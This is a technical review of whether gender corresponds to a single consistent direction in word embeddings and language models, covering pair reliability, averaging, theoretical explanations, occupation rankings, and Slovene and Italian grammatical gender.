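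The pairs' agreement on whether a profession was male or female had a kappa of 0.45 for the WEAT score, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for the neighbourhood score, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Under RIPA, "surgeon" was male with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". Only about a quarter of the professions had the same gender with all ten pairs under the WEAT score or RIPA. Switching from one pair to another moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation of the scores of common words in 66% to 71% of cases, depending on the measure.

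Basic geometry predicts much of this disagreement. The chance that two differences give a random vector opposite signs is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, so two differences 60 degrees apart disagree on a third of random vectors. Ten differences that are all 60 degrees apart from each other give a random vector the same sign 2 times in 11, or 18% of the time. The professions were only slightly more consistent, at about 25%.

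Zhang and colleagues confirmed that word pairs gave more similar results for the professions when they were more parallel, as measured by the cosine between their differences. The choice of pair also mattered more than the choice between RIPA and the WEAT score, whose results agreed with an average kappa of 0.83 when both used the same pair.

Small changes in word form had large effects. WEAT scores based on "gal" and "guy" had an agreement of just 0.03 with those based on "Gal" and "Guy", perhaps because the capitalised forms are also first names. With "she" and "he" as the pair, "surgeon" was scored as male but "surgeons" as female. It is hard to see how a social stereotype about surgeons could explain that difference.

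The test by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which every pair did well, used strongly gendered words suggested by crowd workers, such as "waitress". A direction can be quite inaccurate and still put these words on the correct side, whereas many occupations are close to the boundary. Zhang and colleagues tried two harder lists, one of 26 animal names, such as "lioness" and "rooster", and one of 58 trait words from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 psychological questionnaire that treats "compassionate" as feminine and "assertive" as masculine.

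The table compares the two studies. The last two columns use the WEAT score. Half of the animal names are female, so the kappa values for animals convert directly into numbers of correct answers.

| Pair | Definitional words, accuracy | Stereotypical words, accuracy | Animals correct, out of 26 | Traits, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she, he | 92% | 89% | 20 | 0.35 |
| her, his | 84% | 87% | 18 | 0.37 |
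| woman, man | 90% | 83% | 20 | 0.07 |
| Mary, John | 75% | 87% | 20 | -0.03 |
| herself, himself | 93% | 89% | 20 | 0.14 |
| daughter, son | 93% | 91% | 17 | 0.03 |
| mother, father | 91% | 85% | 16 | 0.45 |
| gal, guy | 85% | 85% | 19 | 0.39 |
| girl, boy | 90% | 86% | 20 | -0.08 |
| female, male | 84% | 75% | 14 | 0.01 |

The best pair for traits, "mother" and "father", was one of the worst for animals. "Woman" and "man" did well on animals but barely better than chance on traits. This fits the first of Bolukbasi and colleagues' reasons, that each pair has its own biases: "mother" probably occurs near words about care more often than "woman" does. With so few animals, though, a gap of three or four could easily be chance, and some names, such as "lion", can refer to either sex. Low agreement on the traits may also mean that gender associations in news articles from this century differ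 from those in a 1970s questionnaire.

### How far averaging helps

An obvious objection to Zhang and colleagues' work is that they tested pairs one at a time, and nobody should rely on a single pair. Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs because single pairs are unreliable. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) provide the best evidence for this objection in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*. They collected 23 gender pairs and trained word2vec and GloVe embeddings on three bodies of text, two from Reddit and one from Wikipedia. They trained each combination of method and text 32 times with different random starting values.

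Most words and pairs got similar scores from one training run to the next, so random starting values are unlikely to explain why pairs give different results. But all 32 runs used the same text, and a different sample could still have changed the scores. The runs therefore don't settle Bolukbasi and colleagues' point about random word counts.

Du and colleagues also found that the 23 pairs were generally consistent with one another. They measured this with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to judge whether the questions in a test measure the same thing, and most values were at least 0.7, the usual threshold. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but alpha describes the reliability of the whole set and rises with the number of items. If the scores from different pairs have equal variances and an average correlation of r, then

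alpha = n r / (1 + (n - 1) r)

With 23 pairs, alpha reaches 0.7 when r is only 0.09, so a set of pairs can pass the test even if any two of them agree very little. The two studies are compatible because averaging 23 unreliable pairs gives a much more reliable measure.

Du and colleagues found low consistency between three scoring rules (the WEAT score, RIPA and the neighbourhood score), even though word scores from any two of them had correlations of at least 0.84. Averaging over word pairs does not remove this disagreement. The choice between word2vec and GloVe explained 43% of the variation in how well the rules agreed on a word, while the choice of training text explained only about 3%.

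The same arithmetic as before shows how much averaging can achieve. Suppose two researchers each average ten different pairs, and that all 20 differences have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with one another. The cosine between the two averages is

nc / (1 + (n - 1)c) = 5 / 5.5 ≈ 0.91

The two averaged directions would be about 25 degrees apart and would give opposite signs to one random vector in seven, compared with one in three for directions from single pairs. If the cosine between pairs were 0.25, the averages would be 40 degrees apart and would give opposite signs to more than one in five. The benefit of averaging may be smaller in practice, as Antoniak and Mimno cite an earlier study that found only small improvements from adding more pairs.

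However, even when the average is stable, a new pair may not be closely parallel to it. If all pairs have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, an eleventh pair has a cosine of only 0.67 with the average of the first ten, and averaging more pairs could not raise this above 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. Averaging gives a better estimate of what the pairs have in common, but about half of the squared length of each new difference vector would still lie outside that shared direction. In work on removing bias, Ethayarajh and colleagues make the related point that a word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" need not be neutral between "policeman" and "policewoman".

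Averaging also cancels only what varies from pair to pair, so an association that most of the male words share will remain even if it has nothing to do with the meaning of "male". In the *New York Times* embedding, the five words furthest towards the male end of the component were "his", "himself", "syndergaard" (Noah Syndergaard was a pitcher for the New York Mets), "baseball" and "pitching". Adding more male words from the same articles might not have removed the association with baseball.

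### Choosing better pairs

If an average depends on the word pairs that go into it, researchers need some way to choose the pairs. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 lists of seed words, the words used to define a concept, from 18 influential papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier research, often without checking that they suited the new text. One list of female words included "nanny", "socialite" and "librarians", so a direction based on that list would contain the stereotypes it was meant to measure.

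They then imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women negatively. They measured how close six lists of female words were to unpleasant words, first in embeddings trained on reviews of romance novels and then in embeddings trained on reviews of history and biography books. The lists gave consistent results for romance, but the results for history and biography varied so widely that the scholar's conclusion would depend on the list. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), a reproduction of this research, also found that bias measurements were highly inconsistent between lists that different papers had used for the same category.

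Some pairs of word lists produce a direction that doesn't separate even their own words well. Antoniak and Mimno subtracted the average vector of one list from that of another, ranked the whole vocabulary along the resulting direction, and measured the gap between the two lists' average ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. In an embedding of Wikipedia articles, the gap was 0.91 for lists of family words such as "sister" and "brother". It was only 0.38 for lists that included "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches" on one side and "countryman", "fraternal" and "wizards" on the other. All these words are gendered, but some are rare and others have strong associations besides gender.

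Boutyline and Johnston proposed in 2023 to choose pairs by how parallel they are. Their score, PairDir, measures how well the differences between paired words line up, and they found that it predicted the accuracy of the resulting direction better than other reliability measures did. text2map's *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a guide to a text-analysis program, explains the score and applies it to eight pairs that contrast soft with hard in the Google News embedding. The average score was 0.17, and "delicate" and "dense" scored almost exactly 0, which marks them as a pair to replace. The ten gender pairs in the same embedding have an average cosine of 0.5, so gender looks unusually consistent by comparison.

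To replace "delicate", Boutyline and Johnston tried about 100,000 words in its place, then searched the 100 highest-scoring words for one with a suitable meaning. Checking the meaning is essential because unsuitable words can also score well. In a text2map test of 100 random words as partners for "dense", "vomitous" scored highest and "womanhood" was in the top ten.

Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues (2026) proposed another reliability score for word lists in *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces*. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) combined seed words with people's ratings of where other words fall on a scale. This predicted properties such as size, danger and formality markedly better, especially where seed words alone had worked badly. They did not evaluate it on gender.

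Selecting word pairs because they are parallel is a sensible way to build a measuring tool, but it makes the pairs weak evidence that gender has one direction. The same is true of the 150 analogies, which a program picked for their alignment. To test whether gender has one direction, researchers have to choose pairs by meaning before looking at the vectors, and keep the pairs that don't fit.

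## Why would pair differences line up, and why do they diverge?

Pair differences line up when replacing a male word with its female counterpart changes the surrounding words in the same way for every pair. If "she" is eight times as common near "woman" as near "man", it must also be eight times as common near "queen" as near "king", and the ratios for every other context word must match across pairs too. Real text meets this condition only partly, because queens differ from kings in ways that women in general do not differ from men.

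### From word counts to vectors

The condition follows from what word2vec computes. In its most common version, the program gives each word two vectors: a word vector w, which becomes the embedding, and a context vector c, which represents the word when it appears near another one. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that training reaches its optimum when

w · c = PMI(w, c) - log k

Here k is the number of random words that the program draws for each real neighbour. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

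PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] = log [p(c | w) / p(c)]

The term p(c | w) is the probability that a word near w is c. If "throne" makes up 1 in 10,000 words of a text but 1 in 100 of the words near "queen", the PMI of the two words is log 100, or about 4.6.

Subtracting the equation for "king" from the one for "queen" cancels log k and p(c), which are the same in both:

(queen - king) · c ≈ log [p(c | queen) / p(c | king)]

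The relation is only approximate because a few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce a table with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary.

If the context vectors point in enough different directions, these dot products determine the whole difference vector. "Queen" minus "king" then equals "woman" minus "man" exactly when the two pairs have the same ratio for every context word. *GloVe: Global Vectors for Word Representation* (2014) conjectured this, and *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proved it for a word2vec model that reproduces the PMI values without error.

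For the differences to be parallel, the log ratios only have to be proportional, not equal. If every log ratio for "queen" and "king" were half the one for "woman" and "man", the royal difference would be half as long but point the same way. For example, if "she" were eight times as common near "woman" as near "man", it would be about 2.8 times as common near "queen" as near "king".

### The gender term and the interaction

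We can split the log probability of a context word into three parts:

log p(c | r, g) = R_r(c) + g · G(c) + g · I_r(c)

Here r is the role, such as royalty, and g is +½ for the female word and -½ for the male one. The two words share the role term R. The gender term G is the same in every role, and the interaction I is whatever remains. Subtracting the male word from the female one leaves G(c) + I_r(c), so G is the shared direction and I makes the differences vary between pairs.

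The numbers in this table are invented. They show how often each context word occurs per 10,000 words near the word at the top of the column. The logarithms are base 2, so a log ratio of 3 means eight times as often.

| Context | man | woman | Log ratio | king | queen | Log ratio | Gender term | Interaction, royal pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 10 | 80 | 3 | 5 | 40 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
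| dress | 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| chess | 4 | 1 | -2 | 16 | 16 | 0 | -1 | 1 |
| throne | 1 | 1 | 0 | 64 | 16 | -2 | -1 | -1 |

The two pairs agree on "she" and "dress" but disagree on "chess" and "throne". In this example, "chess" is more common near "man" than near "woman", but equally common near "king" and "queen" because both are chess pieces. The pairs disagree on "throne" because more kings than queens have ruled. If we use the log ratios as coordinates, the cosine between the two differences is 13/17, or about 0.76.

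The pair "man" and "woman" also has an interaction, opposite to the one in the last column. It has associations of its own, so it isn't a neutral standard for the other pairs. "Throne" is equally common near "man" and "woman", but its gender term is -1 because the term averages only two pairs and the other pair has a log ratio of -2. If one pair in ten had a log ratio of -2 and the rest had 0, the gender term would be -0.2.

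Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for the cosine in a case like this, with two roles and an interaction perpendicular to the gender term:

cos = (1 - ν) / (1 + ν)

where ν is the squared length of the interaction divided by that of the gender term. In the table ν is 2/15, which gives 13/17 again. For the ten pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, the average cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a ν of one third.

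Yang and colleagues also derived how the cosine affects a classifier that learns gender from one role and is applied to another, with its dividing line moved to the midpoint of the new role. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, its error rate is about Φ(-D cos / 2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and D is the distance between the male and female averages in the new role, measured in standard deviations. With a D of 4, the error rate is 2% at a cosine of 1, 16% at 0.5 and 50% at 0. The classifier can therefore still be useful when the two roles' gender differences are 60 degrees apart, if the male and female groups are well separated.

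### Why the interaction might be small

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of text in which the interaction is zero. It treats each word as a list of two-valued attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not royal, and assumes that each attribute affects the neighbouring words independently. The probability that two words occur together is then a product with one factor per attribute. "King" and "queen" differ only in the gender factor, as do "man" and "woman", so the ratios match exactly.

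This result requires the logarithm. Suppose being royal makes "crown" 20 times as likely to appear nearby, and being female makes it twice as likely. In the raw ratios, the gap between "queen" and "king" is 20 times as large as the gap between "woman" and "man", but after taking logarithms, both gaps are log 2. Korchinski and colleagues built embeddings from Wikipedia word counts, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The embeddings based on logarithms solved analogies more accurately than those based on the raw ratios.

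But the proof that pair differences are parallel assumes that attributes such as gender and rank have independent effects on the contexts in which a word appears, and words for royalty probably violate that assumption.

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, avoid this assumption by stating the errors explicitly. Their theory uses the idea of a paraphrase: "queen" and "man" together paraphrase "woman" and "king" together if the same words tend to occur near both combinations. They proved that

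queen = king - man + woman + paraphrase error + dependence error

For each context word c, the paraphrase error is log [p(c | queen, man) / p(c | woman, king)]. The dependence error reflects how far the two words in each combination are from occurring independently, and it can be small if both combinations depart from independence in similar ways. Before the model compresses the PMI values into short vectors, the two errors add up to the gap between the pairs' log ratios. For the invented numbers above, the sum would be -2 for "throne" and 2 for "chess".

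This equation holds for any four words, so it predicts parallel differences only if the errors are small. Allen and Hospedales computed these errors for the king and queen analogy in one body of text, and the total was smallest when the fourth word was "queen". Ethayarajh and colleagues object that the theory lacks systematic evidence. Fournier and Dunbar reject the theory in their reply, *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*.

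### The co-occurrence theorem

Ethayarajh and colleagues also derived a condition that depends on how often the words of an analogy occur near one another. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI of two words as

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) = log [p(x | y) p(y | x)]

Under their assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls in a straight line as the csPMI rises, so words that often occur together lie close together. According to their theorem, the analogy between "king" and "queen" and "man" and "woman" holds exactly if and only if three conditions are met:

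- "King" and "queen" have the same csPMI as "man" and "woman".
- "King" and "man" have the same csPMI as "queen" and "woman".
- The four words lie in one plane.

Geometrically, the four words must form a flat shape whose opposite sides are equally long. The "only if" half of the theorem is sound, but these conditions don't guarantee a parallelogram. Suppose "man" is at (0, 0), "woman" at (4, 2), "king" at (2, 2) and "queen" at (6, 0). The shape is flat and its opposite sides are equal, yet the two gender differences are (4, 2) and (4, -2), with a cosine of 0.6. The condition on ratios is therefore the safer test.

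The theorem does help explain which analogies work. Across the 14 categories of the 2013 analogy test, accuracy was lower where the csPMI varied more between pairs, with a correlation of -0.70. For the capitals of well-known countries, the variance was 0.35 and accuracy was 95%. For family words, the category that tests gender, the variance was 2.9 and accuracy was 84%. If the logarithms are natural, this means p(x | y) p(y | x) for a typical family pair differs from the average by a factor of more than five. Gendered pairs therefore fall well short of the exact condition, but most answers still count as correct under the usual test, which excludes the input words.

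*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) criticizes two of the theorem's assumptions. The first is that the embedding reproduces the PMI table exactly, which is impossible with so few dimensions. The second is that context vectors are scaled copies of word vectors, which would require each word's PMI with itself to be positive, but in real text some of these values are negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their conditions idealized and argue that the conditions can explain the pattern even if they don't hold exactly.

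Korchinski and colleagues erased from the Wikipedia counts the co-occurrences between the two members of each pair in a category, such as "king" with "queen". If the distance between two words depended on how often they occur together, this should have moved them, but analogy accuracy hardly changed. The likely reason is that a real embedding has to fit the whole table of counts at once, and the few erased entries have little effect compared with the thousands that record how often "king" and "queen" occur with other words. The gender direction would then come from context words such as "she" and "dress", whether or not "king" and "queen" appear in the same sentences.

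### Why random errors don't hide the direction

Dot products match PMI only roughly, and the errors could be large enough to hide the gender term. In *RAND-WALK*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) found that these errors appear larger than the gap between the best and second-best answers to an analogy question, and they tried to explain why analogies work anyway. In their model, a topic vector drifts slowly through the space over the course of a text, and each word appears with a probability proportional to the exponential of its dot product with the topic vector. If the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the PMI of two words is roughly proportional to the dot product of their vectors.

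The even spread also protects the analogies from noise. The difference between two word vectors has only a few hundred numbers but must fit the log ratios of tens of thousands of context words, so errors that vary randomly from one context word to the next largely cancel. A relation such as gender therefore corresponds approximately to a single direction, even though individual PMI values are unreliable.

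Arora and colleagues found that their vectors were spread fairly evenly, but Ethayarajh and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found otherwise for word2vec. Korchinski and colleagues point out that an even spread would make all the main components of the PMI table equally strong, but these components vary widely in strength. Their model doesn't assume an even spread. As the vocabulary grows, the strength of a two-valued attribute grows almost in proportion to the number of words, while the strength of random errors grows only with the square root of that number. Analogies still worked in simulations with added noise where only 15% of the possible combinations of attributes had a word.

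Both explanations cover independent errors, but the interaction for royalty is correlated across context words. "Throne", "coronation", "reign" and "heir" probably all lean towards "king" for the same historical reason, so fitting more context words would reproduce this difference instead of cancelling it.

### Why next-token prediction might favour parallel differences

A similar argument applies to a large language model's unembedding vectors, even though the model does not learn from a table of word pairs. The dot products of these vectors with the hidden state determine the log-odds of "queen" over "king", so hidden states take the place of context vectors.

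In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) model each token as a combination of two-valued concepts. The preceding text settles some of these concepts. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open. They prove that if the log-odds between the two genders are the same for every pair of tokens in every context that leaves gender open, the pair differences are parallel within the space spanned by those contexts' hidden states. This condition holds when the concepts are independent, but fails if the sentence about the ruler favours "king" over "queen" more strongly than a sentence about a visitor favours "man" over "woman".

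Jiang and colleagues consider this condition too strict for real language, and propose that training itself also pushes the differences to line up. When the text does make gender clear, the probability of a token of the wrong gender should be almost zero, so the model has to make the log-odds very large, which amounts to learning to separate male from female contexts. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps, tends towards the direction that separates the two groups by the widest margin. If the contexts are the same for every gendered pair, every difference turns towards that direction. In a simplified version of the problem, they prove that the cosine between any two differences approaches 1 as training continues.

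In their simulations, which had three to seven concepts with randomly chosen dependencies, the average cosine was between 0.97 and nearly 1, so dependence between concepts doesn't have to prevent parallel differences. The result held in further simulations that left out some combinations of concepts. English has similar gaps, since most things have no common word for a male or female version. The cosines they measured in Llama-2 were lower, which they attribute to the complexity of language and to concepts that may need more than one dimension.

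*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, properties such as exactly parallel differences hold in all models that give exactly the same next-token probabilities or in none of them, so exact parallelism can't be an accident of just one of these models. The cosine between differences can still vary among them when the differences are not exactly parallel. The training procedure can also still matter, because real models match the probabilities in their training text only approximately.

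Yang and colleagues tried to explain why alignment in real networks usually stops short of a cosine of 1. They studied a simple network that learns two concepts with two values each, such as shape and colour, and solved the equations for the whole course of its training. The cosine at the end is

cos = (1 - √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

where ν_x measures the interaction in the inputs and ν_y the interaction in the outputs that the network has to learn. The alignment becomes perfect if either one is free of interaction. If the cosine between the differences is 0.5 in the inputs and 0.93 in the outputs, the network ends at about 0.8.

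For gender, this means a language model should not be expected to reach perfect alignment if both the text it reads and the words it has to predict treat queens and kings differently from other women and men. Alignment can also rise above its final value during training and then fall back, so two models may differ partly because their training stopped at different points. These solutions are for a network much simpler than a language model, but Yang and colleagues did test one prediction on Gemma 4, an open model from Google, using pairs such as "man" and "hombre". As predicted, removing a nonlinear step from one layer made the differences more parallel for all 18 language concepts they tried, which did not include gender.

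### Where the divergence comes from

Some of the divergence between pairs is error caused by small counts. If "she" occurs 8 times near one word and once near its counterpart, the natural log of the ratio is 2.1, but its standard error is about 1.1. With 800 and 100 occurrences, the ratio is the same but the standard error is 0.1. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that word2vec's errors in reproducing PMI values also shrink as words become more frequent. More text reduces both kinds of error, and averaging over pairs partly cancels them.

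A word's other senses also affect the difference vector, and more text doesn't remove their effect. Suppose one use of "queen" in ten refers to the rock band, and "guitar" occurs 40 times per 10,000 words near the band's name but only 0.1 times near either monarch. "Guitar" is then about 41 times as common near "queen" as near "king", a larger ratio than the one for "she" in the table, so even a minority sense can have a large influence on the difference vector. Few other female words are also band names, so averaging over many pairs mostly removes this influence from the gender direction, but it remains in the difference between "queen" and "king".

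Pairs in which the male word also serves as the general one diverge in a more systematic way. Suppose that "she" occurs 80 times per 10,000 words near female performers and 10 times near male ones, and that "beard" occurs once and 8 times. If "actor" referred only to men, the base-2 log ratio of "actress" to "actor" would be 3 for "she" and -3 for "beard". If 30% of the people called actors are women, the ratios become 1.4 and -2.6. The difference vector gets shorter and also turns, because the log ratios shrink more for feminine context words than for masculine ones. The difference vectors of all such pairs turn in a similar way, so averaging "actress" and "actor" with "hostess" and "host" doesn't remove the effect. "Mother" and "father" don't have this problem, which is one reason to expect family words and occupation words to give somewhat different directions.

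Associations that belong to a role, such as the one between kings and thrones, are also real differences in how words are used. If most roles share an association, such as a possible one between men and power, averaging the pair differences leaves it in the gender direction. The direction then accurately summarizes the text, but it no longer represents only the meaning of "male" and "female".

The training method can add to these differences. In their later paper on bias, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the gender associations of words in a word2vec embedding with those in its training text. For most words, the embedding was no more gendered than the text on average. But gender associations were stronger in the embedding than in the text for words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", and for stereotyped words, such as "nurse".

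A low cosine between two pair differences could come from any of these causes. Training the same method on two separate samples of similar text would help tell them apart, because errors from small counts should differ between the samples, while the effects of words' other senses, masculine forms used for people in general, and role-specific associations should appear in both.

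## Do occupations follow the same direction as royalty and family words?

Occupations only partly follow the same direction as royalty and family words. A direction computed from "she" and "he" ranks English occupations roughly in line with people's gender stereotypes. In Slovene, where most occupations have a masculine and a feminine form, adding the average difference between words like "brother" and "sister" to one form often gives the other. But a direction can rank occupations well while accounting for very little of the difference between any two of them. In languages with grammatical gender, part of the difference between an occupation's two forms may also come from grammatical gender, which separates words for things, such as "soup" and "century", as well.

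### Ranking English occupations

To score an occupation, a researcher projects its vector onto the gender direction. If both vectors have length 1, the score is their cosine. Bolukbasi and colleagues scored occupations along "she" minus "he" in the Google News embedding. The occupations that scored most female were "homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian", and those that scored most male were "maestro", "skipper", "protege" and "philosopher". The researchers left out words such as "businesswoman", whose spelling indicates gender. "Maestro" and "protégé" are masculine forms in Italian and French, so their scores may also be partly definitional.

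Ten crowd workers then judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, giving each a rating from 0 to 10. The Spearman correlation between these ratings and the scores was 0.51. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the projection in a GloVe embedding of web pages, the rankings from the two embeddings had a correlation of 0.81.

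The two embeddings' rankings therefore matched each other more closely than the first embedding's ranking matched people's votes. Ten votes make a coarse scale with many ties, which lowers the correlation with the embedding. News and web text may also share gender patterns that people don't think of as stereotypes. Both embeddings' rankings used the same word pair, "she" and "he", so their correlation doesn't reflect the disagreement between pairs that Zhang and colleagues found.

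An occupation's score depends on more than how often it occurs next to a gendered word. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers mention gender when it is unusual. Counting such phrases would make "nurse" more male than "quarterback". The embedding still puts "nurse" on the female side, presumably because it reflects all the other words that occur near "nurse".

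To summarise the scores of many words in one number, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined direct bias as

DirectBias_c = (1 / |N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

where g is the gender direction, N is a set of words that should be neutral, |N| is the number of words in it, and the sum runs over every word w in N. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 0, any word with a nonzero component along g counts fully, which would suit a decision such as college admissions, where even a slight preference is unacceptable. With c = 1, the measure is the average absolute cosine. For 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, it was 0.08.

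Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But a random vector in 300 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with any fixed direction, so 0.08 is less than twice the chance level. A word with a cosine of 0.08 has only 0.6% of its squared length along the gender direction. The formula also discards the sign of each score, so the result would be the same if every occupation leaned male. The correlation with people's ratings is better evidence that the direction is meaningful for occupations.

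### Why a good ranking needs so little

A nurse and a doctor, like a programmer and a homemaker, differ in much besides gender, so most of the difference between their vectors must lie along other directions. The ranking depends only on the component along the gender direction, however small it is.

Scores for a similar pair show how small it can be. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, give the dot product of "he" minus "she" with "manager" as 0.06 and with "nurse" as -0.10, in a word2vec embedding of English Wikipedia. Suppose that "he" and "she" have a cosine of 0.6 and "manager" and "nurse" a cosine of 0.3. The two differences then have lengths of about 0.89 and 1.18, and the cosine between them is

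0.16 / (0.89 × 1.18) ≈ 0.15

The direction puts both occupations on the expected side even though the difference between them is almost perpendicular to it, at 81 degrees. The ten pairs' success in sorting the crowd workers' stereotypical words is therefore evidence that the differences share a component, but not that they are parallel.

A pair of words that aren't explicitly about gender can still sort occupations partly by gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto "softball" minus "football" and found "pitcher", "bookkeeper" and "receptionist" at the softball end. To measure how much of an occupation's similarity to "softball" came from gender, they removed the gender component from both words' vectors, scaled the vectors back to length 1, and calculated how much the similarity fell. The drop was 67% for "receptionist" but -1% for "pitcher", as expected for a softball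 term. A plausible ranking of occupations by gender therefore doesn't prove that the axis mainly represents gender.

Royal words fit this pattern too. In Zhang and colleagues' test, most professions had the same gender whether it was measured with "king" and "queen" or with "man" and "woman", but too many differed for the two pairs to be interchangeable.

### Occupations that come in pairs

The strict test of parallelism requires occupations with paired male and female words. English has few such pairs, and in many of them linguists call the female form marked because it adds an ending to the male one, as "actress" does. Pairs such as "policeman" and "policewoman" are more balanced, but they contain the words "man" and "woman". This doesn't affect word2vec, which treats each word as an indivisible unit, but in any model that uses spelling it could make the differences between male and female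 word vectors more alike.

Slovene is a better test case because most of its occupations have a masculine and a feminine form, such as "učitelj" and "učiteljica" (teacher). In *Primerjava slovenskih besednih vektorskih vložitev z vidika spola na analogijah poklicev*, Supej, Ulčar and colleagues (2020) compiled 234 such pairs from the official classification of occupations, leaving out ambiguous words such as "detektivka", which can mean a female detective or a detective novel. They then averaged the differences between the word vectors in 12 pairs of words for people, such as "brat" and "sestra" (brother and sister). If occupations follow the same direction, adding this average to the vector for a masculine form should give a vector close to that of the feminine form, and subtracting it from the feminine should give one close to the masculine. None of the 12 pairs names an occupation, so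 the test shows whether the difference carries over from other words for people to occupations.

The table gives their results for five embeddings, with missing words counted as errors. The last two columns come from a follow-up, *Slovene and Croatian word embeddings in terms of gender occupational analogies* (Ulčar, Supej and colleagues, 2021). The last column gives the share of questions for which the start word was the nearest word before the program excluded it.

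| Embedding | Feminine to masculine, correct | Masculine to feminine, correct | Feminine forms in the vocabulary | Start word nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, CLARIN.SI | 78% | 76% | 93% | 32% |
| fastText, EMBEDDIA (100 dimensions) | 66% | 67% | 73% | 14% |
| fastText.cc | 45% | 64% | 74% | 83% |
| word2vec, Kontekst.io | 45% | 40% | 67% | 48% |
| ELMo, top layer | 28% | 29% | 32% | 6% |

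Many of the errors come from missing words. ELMo, an early contextual model whose vectors the researchers averaged over many sentences, found 28% to 29% of the answers, but its vocabulary contained only 32% of the feminine forms. Ulčar and colleagues report that the embeddings typically lacked feminine forms for jobs such as carpenter and car mechanic, and masculine forms for jobs such as seamstress. The remaining pairs are probably for less stereotyped jobs, where the difference between the masculine and feminine forms should be closest to the one between "brother" and "sister".

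These results are stronger evidence than the English analogies. In Linzen's unrestricted test in English, the start word nearly always came first. In the 100-dimensional EMBEDDIA embedding, it came first for only 14% of questions. Even if excluding the start word corrected all of those answers, at least half of all answers would have been right without the exclusion.

But passing the unrestricted test doesn't require a high cosine if the two forms of a word are close together. The threshold is 0.5 when the differences are equally long, but a cosine of just over 0.25 is enough when the difference between the two forms is half as long as the average difference. FastText makes short differences likely because it builds each word's vector partly from vectors for short strings of letters, and "učitelj" and "učiteljica" share most of those strings. Many occupation differences also have a part in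 common because the words have the same endings. ELMo also uses letters, but word2vec doesn't. Word2vec did much worse than the best fastText embedding, though its training text was also different.

Averaging helped, but less than the raw scores suggest. Supej and colleagues also tried the single pair "moški" and "ženska" (man and woman). For feminine start words in the CLARIN.SI embedding, leaving out words with no vector, accuracy was 8% with the single pair and 78% with the average. The single pair's accuracy rose to 65% when they reduced all words to their dictionary forms. Slovene nouns change their endings with grammatical case, so most of the single pair's original wrong answers were probably other case forms of the start word.

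Both papers treat low accuracy as a sign of gender bias, on the grounds that an unbiased embedding would lead exactly to the occupation's other gender form. Some errors fit that reading. For "rudar" (a male miner), the word2vec embedding's answers included the Slovene words for Barbie, witch and princess. A Croatian embedding gave "footballer" as the male counterpart of a female fashion model. Other errors have simpler causes. For example, "šivilja" (seamstress) led to "krojač" (tailor) because the masculine form of "šivilja" wasn't in the vocabulary.

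### Separating grammatical gender from the gender of people

Languages with many paired occupations usually also have grammatical gender, which complicates the test because agreement puts inanimate nouns in gendered contexts too. When Gonen and colleagues projected Italian nouns onto "lui" minus "lei" (he minus she), "secolo" (century, masculine) scored 0.073 and "zuppa" (soup, feminine) scored -0.079. These scores are about as far from zero as those for "manager" and "nurse" in English, so Italian scores can't be read simply as stereotypes.

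They confirmed the effect with 529 pairs of nouns for things. In Italian, pairs with the same grammatical gender had an average cosine of 0.442 and pairs with different genders 0.385, a gap of 0.057, compared with only 0.009 for the English translations of the same pairs. Removing the component along a gender direction based on words for people reduced the Italian gap only to 0.049, so most of the grammatical signal must lie elsewhere in the space. Changing the training text worked better. They replaced every context word with its masculine form in Italian, or with its dictionary form in German, so that agreement no longer indicated a noun's gender. Among the most similar Italian nouns, this cut the gap between same-gender and different-gender pairs in the nearest-neighbour rankings from about 8,100 places to 1,800.

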